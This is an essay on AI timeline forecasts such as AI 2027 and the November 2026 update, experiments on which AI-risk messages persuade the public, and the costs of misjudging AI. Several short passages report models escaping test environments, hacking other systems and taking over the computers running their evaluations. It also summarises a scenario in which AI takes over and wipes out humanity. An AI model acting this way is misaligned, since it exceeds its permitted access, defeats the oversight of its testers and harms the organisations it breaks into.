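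Whether AI can speed its own spread seems to depend on what is causing the delay. A capable AI can do the work that holds up adoption, such as converting records or rewriting manuals. More intelligence helps less when adoption requires permission, such as a licence or a clinical trial, although somebody may still be able to change the rules. This happened with electricity, where David and Wright note that power companies expanded partly because political changes let them escape regulation by individual towns.

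Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make changing such rules part of their programme. They announced a new research organisation on 10 November 2026 and described its outlook with a two-by-two chart, which sorts people by how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. People who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks are in the corner opposite those who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit them. The three place themselves among those who take both potential and bottlenecks seriously, a position they think too few people hold.

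Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Enthusiasts say that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the trials, but go on to ask what stops researchers from doing more testing in simulation and whether regulators could work differently. On this view, new drugs could spend fewer years in trials, but only if the trials themselves change.

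Their tone has shifted since 2025. The earlier essay rejected a rapid takeoff and didn't try to describe what might come after a long period of gradual change. The newer one expects capabilities to keep improving quickly, and makes AI research done by AI one of the first things to measure. But all three still see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones, and think that human and organisational change will set the pace.

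A chart like this is persuasive partly because its makers chose the axes, and makers of such charts nearly always place their own view in the favoured corner. The chart does at least separate the claim about speed from claims about daily life, which readers often treat as the same.

The argument about bottlenecks is weakest when applied to work inside the AI companies. *Lab vs. Life* explains that *AI as Normal Technology* describes progress that depends on feedback from real use, while the best-known scenario of rapid change has a company developing superintelligence in relative isolation. A company that uses its own models to improve its own models doesn't need to persuade a hospital or a court to adopt anything. Narayanan replies in his slides that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did for decades. That is plausible for driving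 and nursing, which require experience in the real world, but less so for writing code, where a computer can check much of the work immediately.

### A future with dates in it

The scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In the story, AI learns to write code without human help, takes over its own improvement, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one ending, the AI wipes out humanity at the start of the next decade to make room for infrastructure.

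The forecasters' records gave readers some reason to take the scenario seriously. Years earlier, Kokotajlo had written a blog post called *What 2026 Looks Like*. *Introducing AI 2027*, which launched the new scenario, said the post could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed it. One of his co-authors, Eli Lifland, ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND. But a good record on four years of chatbots is only modest evidence about superintelligence, and people tend to hear more about old forecasts that came true than about those that failed.

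A story about rapid AI progress has to explain why people, companies and governments act as they do, so readers can find the step they doubt more easily than they could in a graph. They might accept that AI will write nearly all of a company's code and still doubt that its directors would let it choose the experiments. Dates also let critics check the story, which they couldn't do with a warning that AI will be very powerful some day. When Naam compared OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with the path in *AI 2027*, he found real work lagging far behind it, but he also credited forecasters and the makers of benchmarks with having often been "stunningly accurate".

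The drawback is that added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely if the ones before it have happened. The chance of all ten is only about 11%. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that Gary Marcus compared *AI 2027* to a Netflix thriller and called it "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". That is too harsh, because a scenario can be wrong about most of its plot and right about the general direction, which is roughly how *What 2026 Looks Like* turned out. But the vividness Marcus mocks can mislead readers about how probable the events are.

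A story also has to happen in a particular year, whereas a careful forecast spreads its chances over many. A forecaster might give some milestone a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and smaller chances in each later year. 2027 is the most likely single year, but there is an 80% chance that the milestone arrives in some other year or never, and the chance that it has arrived doesn't pass 50% until 2029. This forecaster could reasonably set a story in 2027 while expecting the milestone to come later.

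Many people took the title of *AI 2027* as a prediction, even though the launch post had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". According to The Independent, the scenario was built around 2027 as the most likely year. Kokotajlo said in the same article that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". In January 2026, the group published a clarification that it had never been confident of human-level AI in 2027 (Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*). Journalists deserve some of the blame for the confusion, but the year in the title also contributed to it.

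### Dates that move

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times, in both directions. At the end of 2025 it moved them later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them earlier again, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still. The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that the crucial step would probably come in 2027.

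| Date of forecast | What the group or its members expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Automated coding and then superintelligence in 2027, as the most likely year |
| End of 2025 | Superintelligence in 2034, according to the group's new model |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo: even odds of an automated coder by mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
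| November 2026 | All the authors: a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because they concern different achievements. An *automated coder* is AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. A *superhuman AI researcher* is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Superintelligence would come later than either. Much of the six-year gap between 2034 and 2028 in the right-hand column therefore reflects the difference between writing code and surpassing humanity, rather than a change in forecasts over a few months. Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder moved by about a year and a half.

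November's change was large. Lifland said on social media that his own median forecast for the superhuman researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that it was progressing roughly twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI (Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)). METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's share of the speed-up put the world five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

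They then projected the new rate forward in several ways. A straight-line projection of AI's research judgment had a superhuman researcher arriving by the end of 2027, and a projection based on how much staff said AI was helping them had it arriving in mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their old model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027.

These dates are tentative, partly because most of the methods rely on METR's report or on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The February date comes from a model whose predictions had just been badly wrong, for reasons its makers couldn't establish. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the report because it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take much of the report on trust. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much".

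None of this makes the revision unreasonable. Forecasters should update when they learn something surprising, and the group had said from the start that it would do so in both directions. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post from the following week, agrees that the dates should be earlier, but puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. It also expresses concern that people are treating superintelligence that year as the baseline rather than a possibility.

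The November update's headline says that the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 "after all". This unhelpfully encourages readers to treat the original scenario as a prediction that looked wrong for a while and is now coming true. Naam, however, puts the same scenario well ahead of what AI does in real offices. Both can be right, because the update uses the pace of research inside a single company and Naam uses the length of real tasks that AI can finish. A story with many parts can be ahead of events on one measure and behind on another. A missed date can also damage its author's credibility, so it is worth knowing beforehand which measure would count as a miss.

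### Making one future look inevitable

Another complaint about such writing is that it makes one future seem unavoidable. Fisher and Severini (2025) make this complaint in *Making AI Inevitable*, which came out three months before *AI 2027* and so criticizes the genre rather than that scenario in particular. They draw mainly on the history of technological prediction, which has a poor record. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams took the rate at which coal extraction was doubling, generalized it into a law of acceleration, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

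Later writers used the same method with better data. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that any one technology levels off, but argues that each gives way to another that climbs more steeply, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He calls the eventual merging of human and machine intelligence our destiny. Fisher and Severini don't think his opponents do much better. Theodore Modis, who believes growth nearly always follows an S-curve, fitted one to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%.

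Some people say that AI will inevitably transform society, while others say only that it probably will. The AI Futures Project belongs to the second group, since it publishes probabilities and revises them. But its scenario reads more like the work of the first group, because the story gives no percentages and each event simply follows the last.

Fisher and Severini's most serious point is that believing an outcome is inevitable can help bring it about. A company or government convinced that somebody will build human-level AI has a strong reason to build it first, and each competitor that reasons this way gives the others more reason to hurry. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much racing has been caused by writing that presents human-level AI as inevitable, and companies would have commercial reasons to race anyway. A frightening forecast can also help people avoid the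 harm it predicts, as when a flood warning leads people to move out. Kokotajlo's group hopes for that effect, since the November update calls for an industry-wide pause.

The update's forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". It therefore describes only what happens if people carry on as they are, but headline writers tend to drop that condition first. Narayanan and Kapoor would go further, because they don't think a technology alone determines its effects. They point out in their guide that hardly anyone foresaw the harm that flattering chatbots would do to some users, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections has not materialised.

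Kokotajlo's group has since published *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a scenario in which people do change course. The United States and China agree to pause frontier research for a couple of years, with elaborate arrangements to prevent cheating. A columnist reviewing it in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* found it a bit like a fairy tale, in which leaders set aside politics and greed for the sake of humanity. He also wondered whether its promise of prosperity would be more persuasive than fear. Kokotajlo answered that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he expected to annoy a lot of people "due to clumsy framing".

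## Which messages change people's minds in experiments?

To test whether a different framing would annoy fewer people, researchers can show people a message and ask them questions afterwards. Several groups have done this with messages about AI since 2025. Many of them want the public to worry more about AI, and some sell advice on messaging, so it helps to know what each group counted as success.

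A message can change what people believe, such as how likely they think a disaster is. It can also make them more concerned without changing any belief, or make them more willing to act, for example by signing a petition. Making their beliefs more accurate is a separate effect. If a leaflet convinced you that burglars were working your street, you would think a break-in was more likely, worry more, and join the neighbourhood watch, whether or not there were any burglars.

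Hardly any study of AI messages has tested whether they make readers' beliefs more accurate. That is understandable for messages about extinction, because nobody knows the right answer. But for messages about AI progress, researchers could check whether readers' guesses move closer to published figures on the length of tasks models can finish and how fast AI prices are falling.

### "How they think"

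Critics often worry that describing AI systems as if they were people, by saying that a model "thinks" or "decides", will make readers overrate them. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They took published articles about large language models and about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products, and made two versions of each. One version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

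Americans recruited online answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages, and answered again. The researchers dropped anyone who did badly on a reading test, which left 815 people. The questions covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will match doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

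The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues measured this with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the results were five times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had an effect of the size the researchers thought plausible. When the results for both technologies were combined, 12 of the 13 measures favoured "no effect" and the other was inconclusive.

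A separate group of 97 people read extracts about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers barely changed. The result on losing control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising because they had just read about catastrophic risks.

The evidence from this group is weaker than the evidence on wording, because the researchers only compared the group's answers before and after reading. People who have just read several pages of warnings can guess what the researchers are looking for. The questions about safety testing also differed between the two surveys, and everyone got them in the same order, so some of the loss of faith may come from the second set being harder. The question about society was the same both times, and the evidence of a change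 in those answers was far stronger. Neither problem affects the comparison of wordings, since readers of both versions answered the same questions.

A writer may still want to avoid saying that a model "thinks" if the word is inaccurate, but using a drier word in a neutral article is unlikely to change anyone's opinion of AI right away. The experiment can't show how years of reading that models "think" might affect people's opinions.

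### The best of eighteen hats

In the study that campaigners cite most often, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues looked for subjects that would move the public to act, which they openly say is their goal. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

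The researchers used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. For each question, they picked the message most likely to make them act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to. Each message came up about three times per person, and its score depended on how often people picked it as most or least likely.

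Jobs ranked first among the themes and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

Forcing people to choose separates messages that they would otherwise all rate as "fairly persuasive", but the scores are only relative. Messages about jobs could have come first without moving anyone to act, and messages about extinction could have come last and still moved some people, since nobody in the study had to sign anything. In the focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

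Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one sentence, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. A better sentence about extinction might also have scored higher, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

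People may find a message compelling without learning much from it. Someone who already fears for their job will probably pick the message about jobs, and may learn nothing from it. The filler argument about music in AI Impacts' polls also rated well despite having little content.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction did badly: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and don't engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three are plausible, but the forced choice didn't test any of them. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate when people read about AI.

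### Britons and data centres

A British trial from March 2026 used a stronger design. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. More than a quarter of them signed a real petition for AI regulation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder new to AI safety, gives the results as scores on an index. Environmental harms scored highest at 100, followed by jobs at 58, relationships at 38 and human extinction at 14. These scores are not percentages of people willing to act.

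In both studies, extinction was the weakest subject for getting people to act. The strongest subject differed, partly because the American study included no environmental messages. Jobs ranked first in the American study but got a middling score in the British one. The studies also differed in country, date and method, so a campaigner would be unwise to treat either ranking as true of people in general.

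The post reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Social Change Lab had expected something like this, since its 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence had put grievances first among five ingredients of a successful movement. But the trial assigned people to topics, not emotions, so anger may not have caused the action. People already inclined to sign petitions may also be quicker to anger.

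The post gives a real-life example of the same pattern. About 300 people came to a London protest held by PauseAI, a group that campaigns about extinction, and the organisers called it a major step forward. A petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because signing a petition is much easier than spending a day on a march, and the town's residents would have lived near the data centre.

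### Bosses, incidents and miracles

Other researchers have asked what makes a warning believable. In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down to show their reactions as they listen to a script. The groups consisted of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script argued that people should worry about future catastrophes because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August sessions, the firm replaced these warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked into other systems. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many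 were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to both sides.

Engagious gives no sample sizes and didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts. The August script also differed in other ways. It admitted that the subject sounded like science fiction, and it said that AI is dehumanising instead of saying that AI makes people dumber. The earlier message had failed because users didn't think AI was making *them* dumber. So the incident probably helped, but nobody can tell how much of the change it caused.

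It makes sense that an event would persuade people who distrust the messenger. A listener who thinks Altman is promoting his product can dismiss his warning more easily than something that happened. But a listener horrified by one incident still hasn't learned how often such incidents happen or how much damage they do.

Engagious also tested a script in favour of AI. Participants didn't believe its promises of exponentially improving health and longevity, abundant food and a booming economy, or its claim that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Yet large majorities in surveys expect AI to bring medical advances. People may accept that AI will help doctors but still disbelieve a script that promises much more.

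Participants also supported specific safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So someone who only wants votes for such rules may not need to convince anyone that AI could become very powerful.

### An evening at Harvard

The audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 heard much more thorough arguments about catastrophe. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put objections to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded.

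Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people in the room. People chose from seven ranges, and the reported figures are the midpoints of those ranges. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which means it moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The actual change could be as small as from 59% to 61%. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

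Newcomers changed their minds most.

| How much they had heard or read beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The last row represents only two people who lowered their estimates, so it is hardly evidence that experts found the talk unconvincing.

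The audience was also unusual. These people had chosen to spend an evening hearing that AI might kill everyone, and they arrived with a median estimate of 50%. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker was one of its two researchers. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll.

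The audience also became more confident in their estimates, especially the newcomers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs with greater clarity. They may be right, but a good talk on either side of an unsettled question could make people more confident without making them more accurate.

### Experts who stayed put

Short texts changed specialists' minds much less. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. Each was randomly assigned one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, Stuart Russell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading.

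Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. The texts were very different, but the experts reacted to them similarly. Field suggests that the experts already saw AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, and that such views are hard to change.

A simpler explanation is that the study was too small to reliably detect a modest effect. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 per text. Prior familiarity with the arguments probably doesn't explain why the experts didn't change their minds, because 63% of them had at most heard the name of *instrumental convergence*, a central idea in the case for worrying about AI. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with very different aims to seek the same means, such as staying switched on.

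Field found that the experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried, and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The survey can't establish this, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and the AI safety researchers in the sample are both worried and well read because of their job.

### Bringing a danger closer

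If dangers fail to move people because they feel distant, a writer could try to make them feel nearer. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The As-If Machine*, using an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives. Each participant described their circumstances, and the system opened a story in which something had gone wrong, which the two then continued together. In one experiment, the story was about the participant waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to medical training. In the other, it was about hackers attacking satellites. Neither story was about danger from AI, so the results apply to AI risk only by analogy.

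The comparison groups either read an expert-written story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated. The two experiments had 1,007 and 894 participants. People who wrote about their own lives felt the danger was closer than those who read the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. A difference of that size would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to above about 64% of it.

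Opinions about what to do changed less evenly. Compared with the expert's story, support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16. Compared with unrelated writing, the rise in support for science funding was too small to rule out chance. The researchers suspect that people's views on science funding are more polarised. They also changed the questions between the two experiments, so part of the difference could come from how they measured opinion.

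The effects tended to be larger among people who knew little about the subject, as at Harvard. So how distant a danger feels depends on more than its subject, and extinction might rank higher than it did if someone found a way to connect it with readers' lives.

But a personal story makes a danger feel closer without making it more likely. The system invents the details, so a reader who imagines a failed satellite ruining their commute learns nothing about the chance of an attack. A personal story about AI would have the same weakness as a detailed scenario such as *AI 2027*.

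### Room for two worries

News headlines about catastrophic risks from AI raised people's concern about those risks without lowering their concern about harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found this in experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They showed people headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI to test some critics' objection that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also reports the result.

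This is the largest of these studies, and it is good evidence that one worry doesn't displace another in a reader's mind. It is weaker evidence about newspapers or parliaments, because a front page has only one lead story and a minister has limited time. The question format also matters. When people rate each worry separately, every rating can go up, whereas Trippenbach's forced choice made them pick one worry over another.

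### Danger gets the tests, power doesn't

Most of these experiments provide evidence about a third claim, that AI is dangerous, and not about the claims that intelligence is powerful and that AI is improving fast. Messages often mix all three. For example, Hou's worried readers saw an extract saying that AI's rapidly progressing capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". If that sentence changed someone's mind, we can't tell whether it was because of the speed of AI progress, the power of AI or the mention of nuclear weapons.

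There is some evidence on how to convince people that AI is improving fast, but most of it is indirect. The pandemic experiments on exponential growth show how to help people project a trend, but none of them concerned AI. In Field's survey, 42% of the experts initially agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far off to worry about, and the readings produced no clear change on such questions. Some also objected to the use of trends. One complained that the reading extrapolated "naively from a graph", and another compared its reasoning to Ray Kurzweil's. Trend graphs that impress laypeople may therefore annoy experts who work with such graphs.

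The power claim has hardly been tested. The closest test is a pilot study by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts. One listed experts' worries, another explained how machines can take a goal too literally, and a third told a story of people gradually losing control. The fourth explained superintelligence using researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of a young businessperson who has to hire far more capable adults.

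After reading the analogy, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were moderately or much more in favour of federal regulation. The gradual story had the largest average effect, but the differences between the texts were small enough to be due to chance.

Wilson's study can't establish his conclusion that a three-minute text can shift opinion. He didn't measure people's views beforehand. He asked them afterwards how much the text had changed their views, which encourages polite answers, especially from the friends and family who made up a fifth of his sample. He also had no comparison group that read a text on another subject. His questions were about concern and regulation, so they couldn't show whether the analogy had convinced readers that a very intelligent machine would be powerful or had merely made them feel sorry for the young businessperson.

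It wouldn't be hard to properly test whether messages teach people how fast AI is improving. Researchers could ask people to guess the length of the programming tasks that the best model can finish half the time, and the length of those it could finish two years ago. Some people would then see METR's graph, some a comparison of prices, and some an unrelated article about gardening. A month later, the researchers would ask again and compare the answers with the published figures. A message might raise concern without making the guesses more accurate, or even make them less accurate by leading people to overestimate what AI can do.

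The power claim is harder to score, because no one can look up how much control a superintelligence would have. But researchers could check whether readers followed the argument. For example, they could ask people who have read about the Squishy Things whether it follows that a powerful machine would want to hurt them. Anyone who says yes has picked up a claim that isn't in the argument.

### Whatever turns people against AI

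Some people object to this kind of research even when it is done well. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, is concerned about organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". His example is a large study by a British group, apparently Social Change Lab. He respects people who sincerely believe that AI might cause extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them.

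Ng thinks that when extinction failed to alarm people, campaigners moved on to warfare, the environment, jobs and children. He accepts that each of these deserves serious attention. But when someone argues against AI, he also considers whether their position is consistent, or whether they are "just promoting whatever concerns they think will sway the public". He gives nuclear power as a warning. He says oil companies spent years stoking fear of it, causing millions of early deaths from air pollution. That example is rather one-sided, since reactors are also very expensive to build.

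The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt made a version of this complaint before Ng's letter. According to a summary in the newsletter Ben's Bites, Weiss-Blatt accused AI safety groups of tailoring their messages by age, gender and politics. One finding was that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

People who favour AI also test messages. For *Persuasion with Precision Winning the AI Argument in the UK* (2026), the consultancy Teneo surveyed the public, members of Parliament and technology professionals. It thinks the technology industry has misread a divided public. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* covers dial tests and tests of how messages affect people's policy priorities, and includes advice for party strategists.

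Trippenbach and colleagues had already defended the campaigners. They argued that people don't act on a danger they can't relate to, and that lobbyists decide an issue while the public ignores it. In their view, campaigners should start with harms that people already care about and connect them to rules that would also help with larger dangers. Anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory safety testing and independent audits. But they admitted that it could lead only to an age limit.

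The LessWrong post on extinction makes a similar case more bluntly: "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." This is close to what Ng is complaining about. But the post also warns against provoking outrage and says the public should understand what it is asking for.

Choosing which true thing to mention first isn't dishonest. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may talk about his grandchildren before his arteries because she knows he will listen. She would be dishonest if she didn't believe what she said, or if he went home believing something false.

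The second of these is a problem for Trippenbach and colleagues. They recommend vivid stories of present harm because people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They acknowledge that this makes a teenager's death like the one they describe seem more common than it may be. Yet they call such stories relevant to raising AI's importance as an issue "regardless of how common they may be". Ng is right to object, because a campaign that follows this advice will mislead people unless it also tells them how rare the cases are.

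Campaigners can also mislead people about their own aims. Parents who sign a petition about chatbots and children may not know that its organisers mainly want to stop superintelligence. Publishing the research helps because anyone, including opponents like Ng, can see why a campaign picked its subject. Social Change Lab promised to make all its results free to read in its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*.

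Some campaigners have turned against the approach for practical reasons. It depends on people who join because of jobs or deepfakes later coming to share the larger worry, but they might leave once they get what they came for. None of these experiments followed people long enough to find out which happens.

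## What goes wrong when either claim is overstated or understated?

A message can persuade people and still leave them with false beliefs about AI, which they then act on. Writers can overstate or understate both how powerful AI is and how fast it is improving. The evidence about mistakes is better for speed than for power, because dated forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong.

### A ship in the Middle East

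In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce an intelligence report claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle (2026) retells CNN's reporting of the incident in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* adds that American aircraft were reportedly in the air before anyone realised the report was wrong.

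Models write as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right. Once a model's guess is formatted as an intelligence report, an officer further up the chain can't easily see where it came from. Models' uneven abilities make this worse, because someone who has watched a model do one expert task well will tend to trust it with the next, which it may do badly. Several US agencies will probably also rely on the same underlying models, as HeadTopics points out. If five agencies ask copies of the same model about a ship and all get the same answer, the president will see what look like five independent opinions but are really one.

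The incident is good evidence that misplaced trust in AI can be dangerous. It is weaker evidence that exaggerated talk about AI causes such trust, since we don't know why the analyst believed the model, and people in a hurry made bad intelligence assessments long before chatbots existed.

Overstating AI's power could also make people give up, because a reader who thinks superintelligence is imminent and unbeatable has little reason to write to a senator about it. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Wong (2025) noticed "a sort of fatalism" among people who warn about AI. Nate Soares told him that "we've run out of time" to put enough technical safeguards in place.

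There isn't much evidence that readers respond this way. Soares himself didn't give up, and seven months later he was still making his case at Harvard. At least one person may have turned to violence instead. The Irish Times' *AI has an awful image problem* describes the arrest of a 20-year-old man after a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Federal officials said he had a document warning of humanity's extinction. One case is weak evidence of how most readers react, but it suggests that violence is a risk as well as despair.

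### "Autocomplete for coding"

The opposite mistake is to say that a language model is "just autocomplete". Developers do first train a model to predict the next piece of a text, much as a phone keyboard does, but the model acquires other skills by learning to predict well. For example, it will do better at predicting the last line of a worked sum if it can do the sum. Developers then train the model further by rewarding it for solving problems, which isn't part of how phone keyboards are trained.

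Gary Marcus made a version of this mistake in an essay he drafted in the summer of 2025 and quotes in a later post, *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do whatever people can do. Marcus saw no evidence that models could outcompete human scientists and technologists "except in menial work, like autocomplete for coding". He listed real failures to support this. Models miscounted letters and broke the rules of chess, and a $55 Atari console could beat them at the game.

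Just over a year later, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Marcus was right about many of the failures, but they were a poor guide to what models could do on other tasks.

People who underrate AI's abilities may not prepare for them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that asked 421 people how likely OpenAI was to raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025. The median answer was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Many respondents had doubted that a model could meaningfully help someone with only basic training. Events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, so the outcome alone doesn't show that they were wrong, and the rating was OpenAI's judgment of its own models. But the post cites another study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated the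 same kind of help.

People can underrate the AI that exists and still be very worried about future AI. Three-quarters of these respondents gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction.

The people who build AI can underestimate it too. By September 2026, as Biddle recounts, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during routine tests. In one incident, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation, according to the introduction to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. The staff who set up these tests presumably didn't think of the models as autocomplete, but they still seem to have built their safeguards for less capable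 systems than the ones they were testing.

### Simon's twenty years and Hinton's five

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man could do. No such machine existed in 1985. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years have passed, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

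Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do, while Hinton was wrong partly about that but more about what a radiologist's job involves. Programs became good at spotting particular abnormalities in scans, but radiologists also discuss cases with other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images.

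The best evidence that such promises damage credibility comes from the 1970s. *NLP Meets the World* (Shomir Wilson, 2025) draws on the computer scientist James Hendler's account of the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when money and interest dried up. One cause was that the US government had cut funding for AI research in the 1970s, which took five to ten years to have an effect because projects with approved grants could continue. To explain the cuts, Hendler quotes a 1973 British report by James Lighthill, who found that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised".

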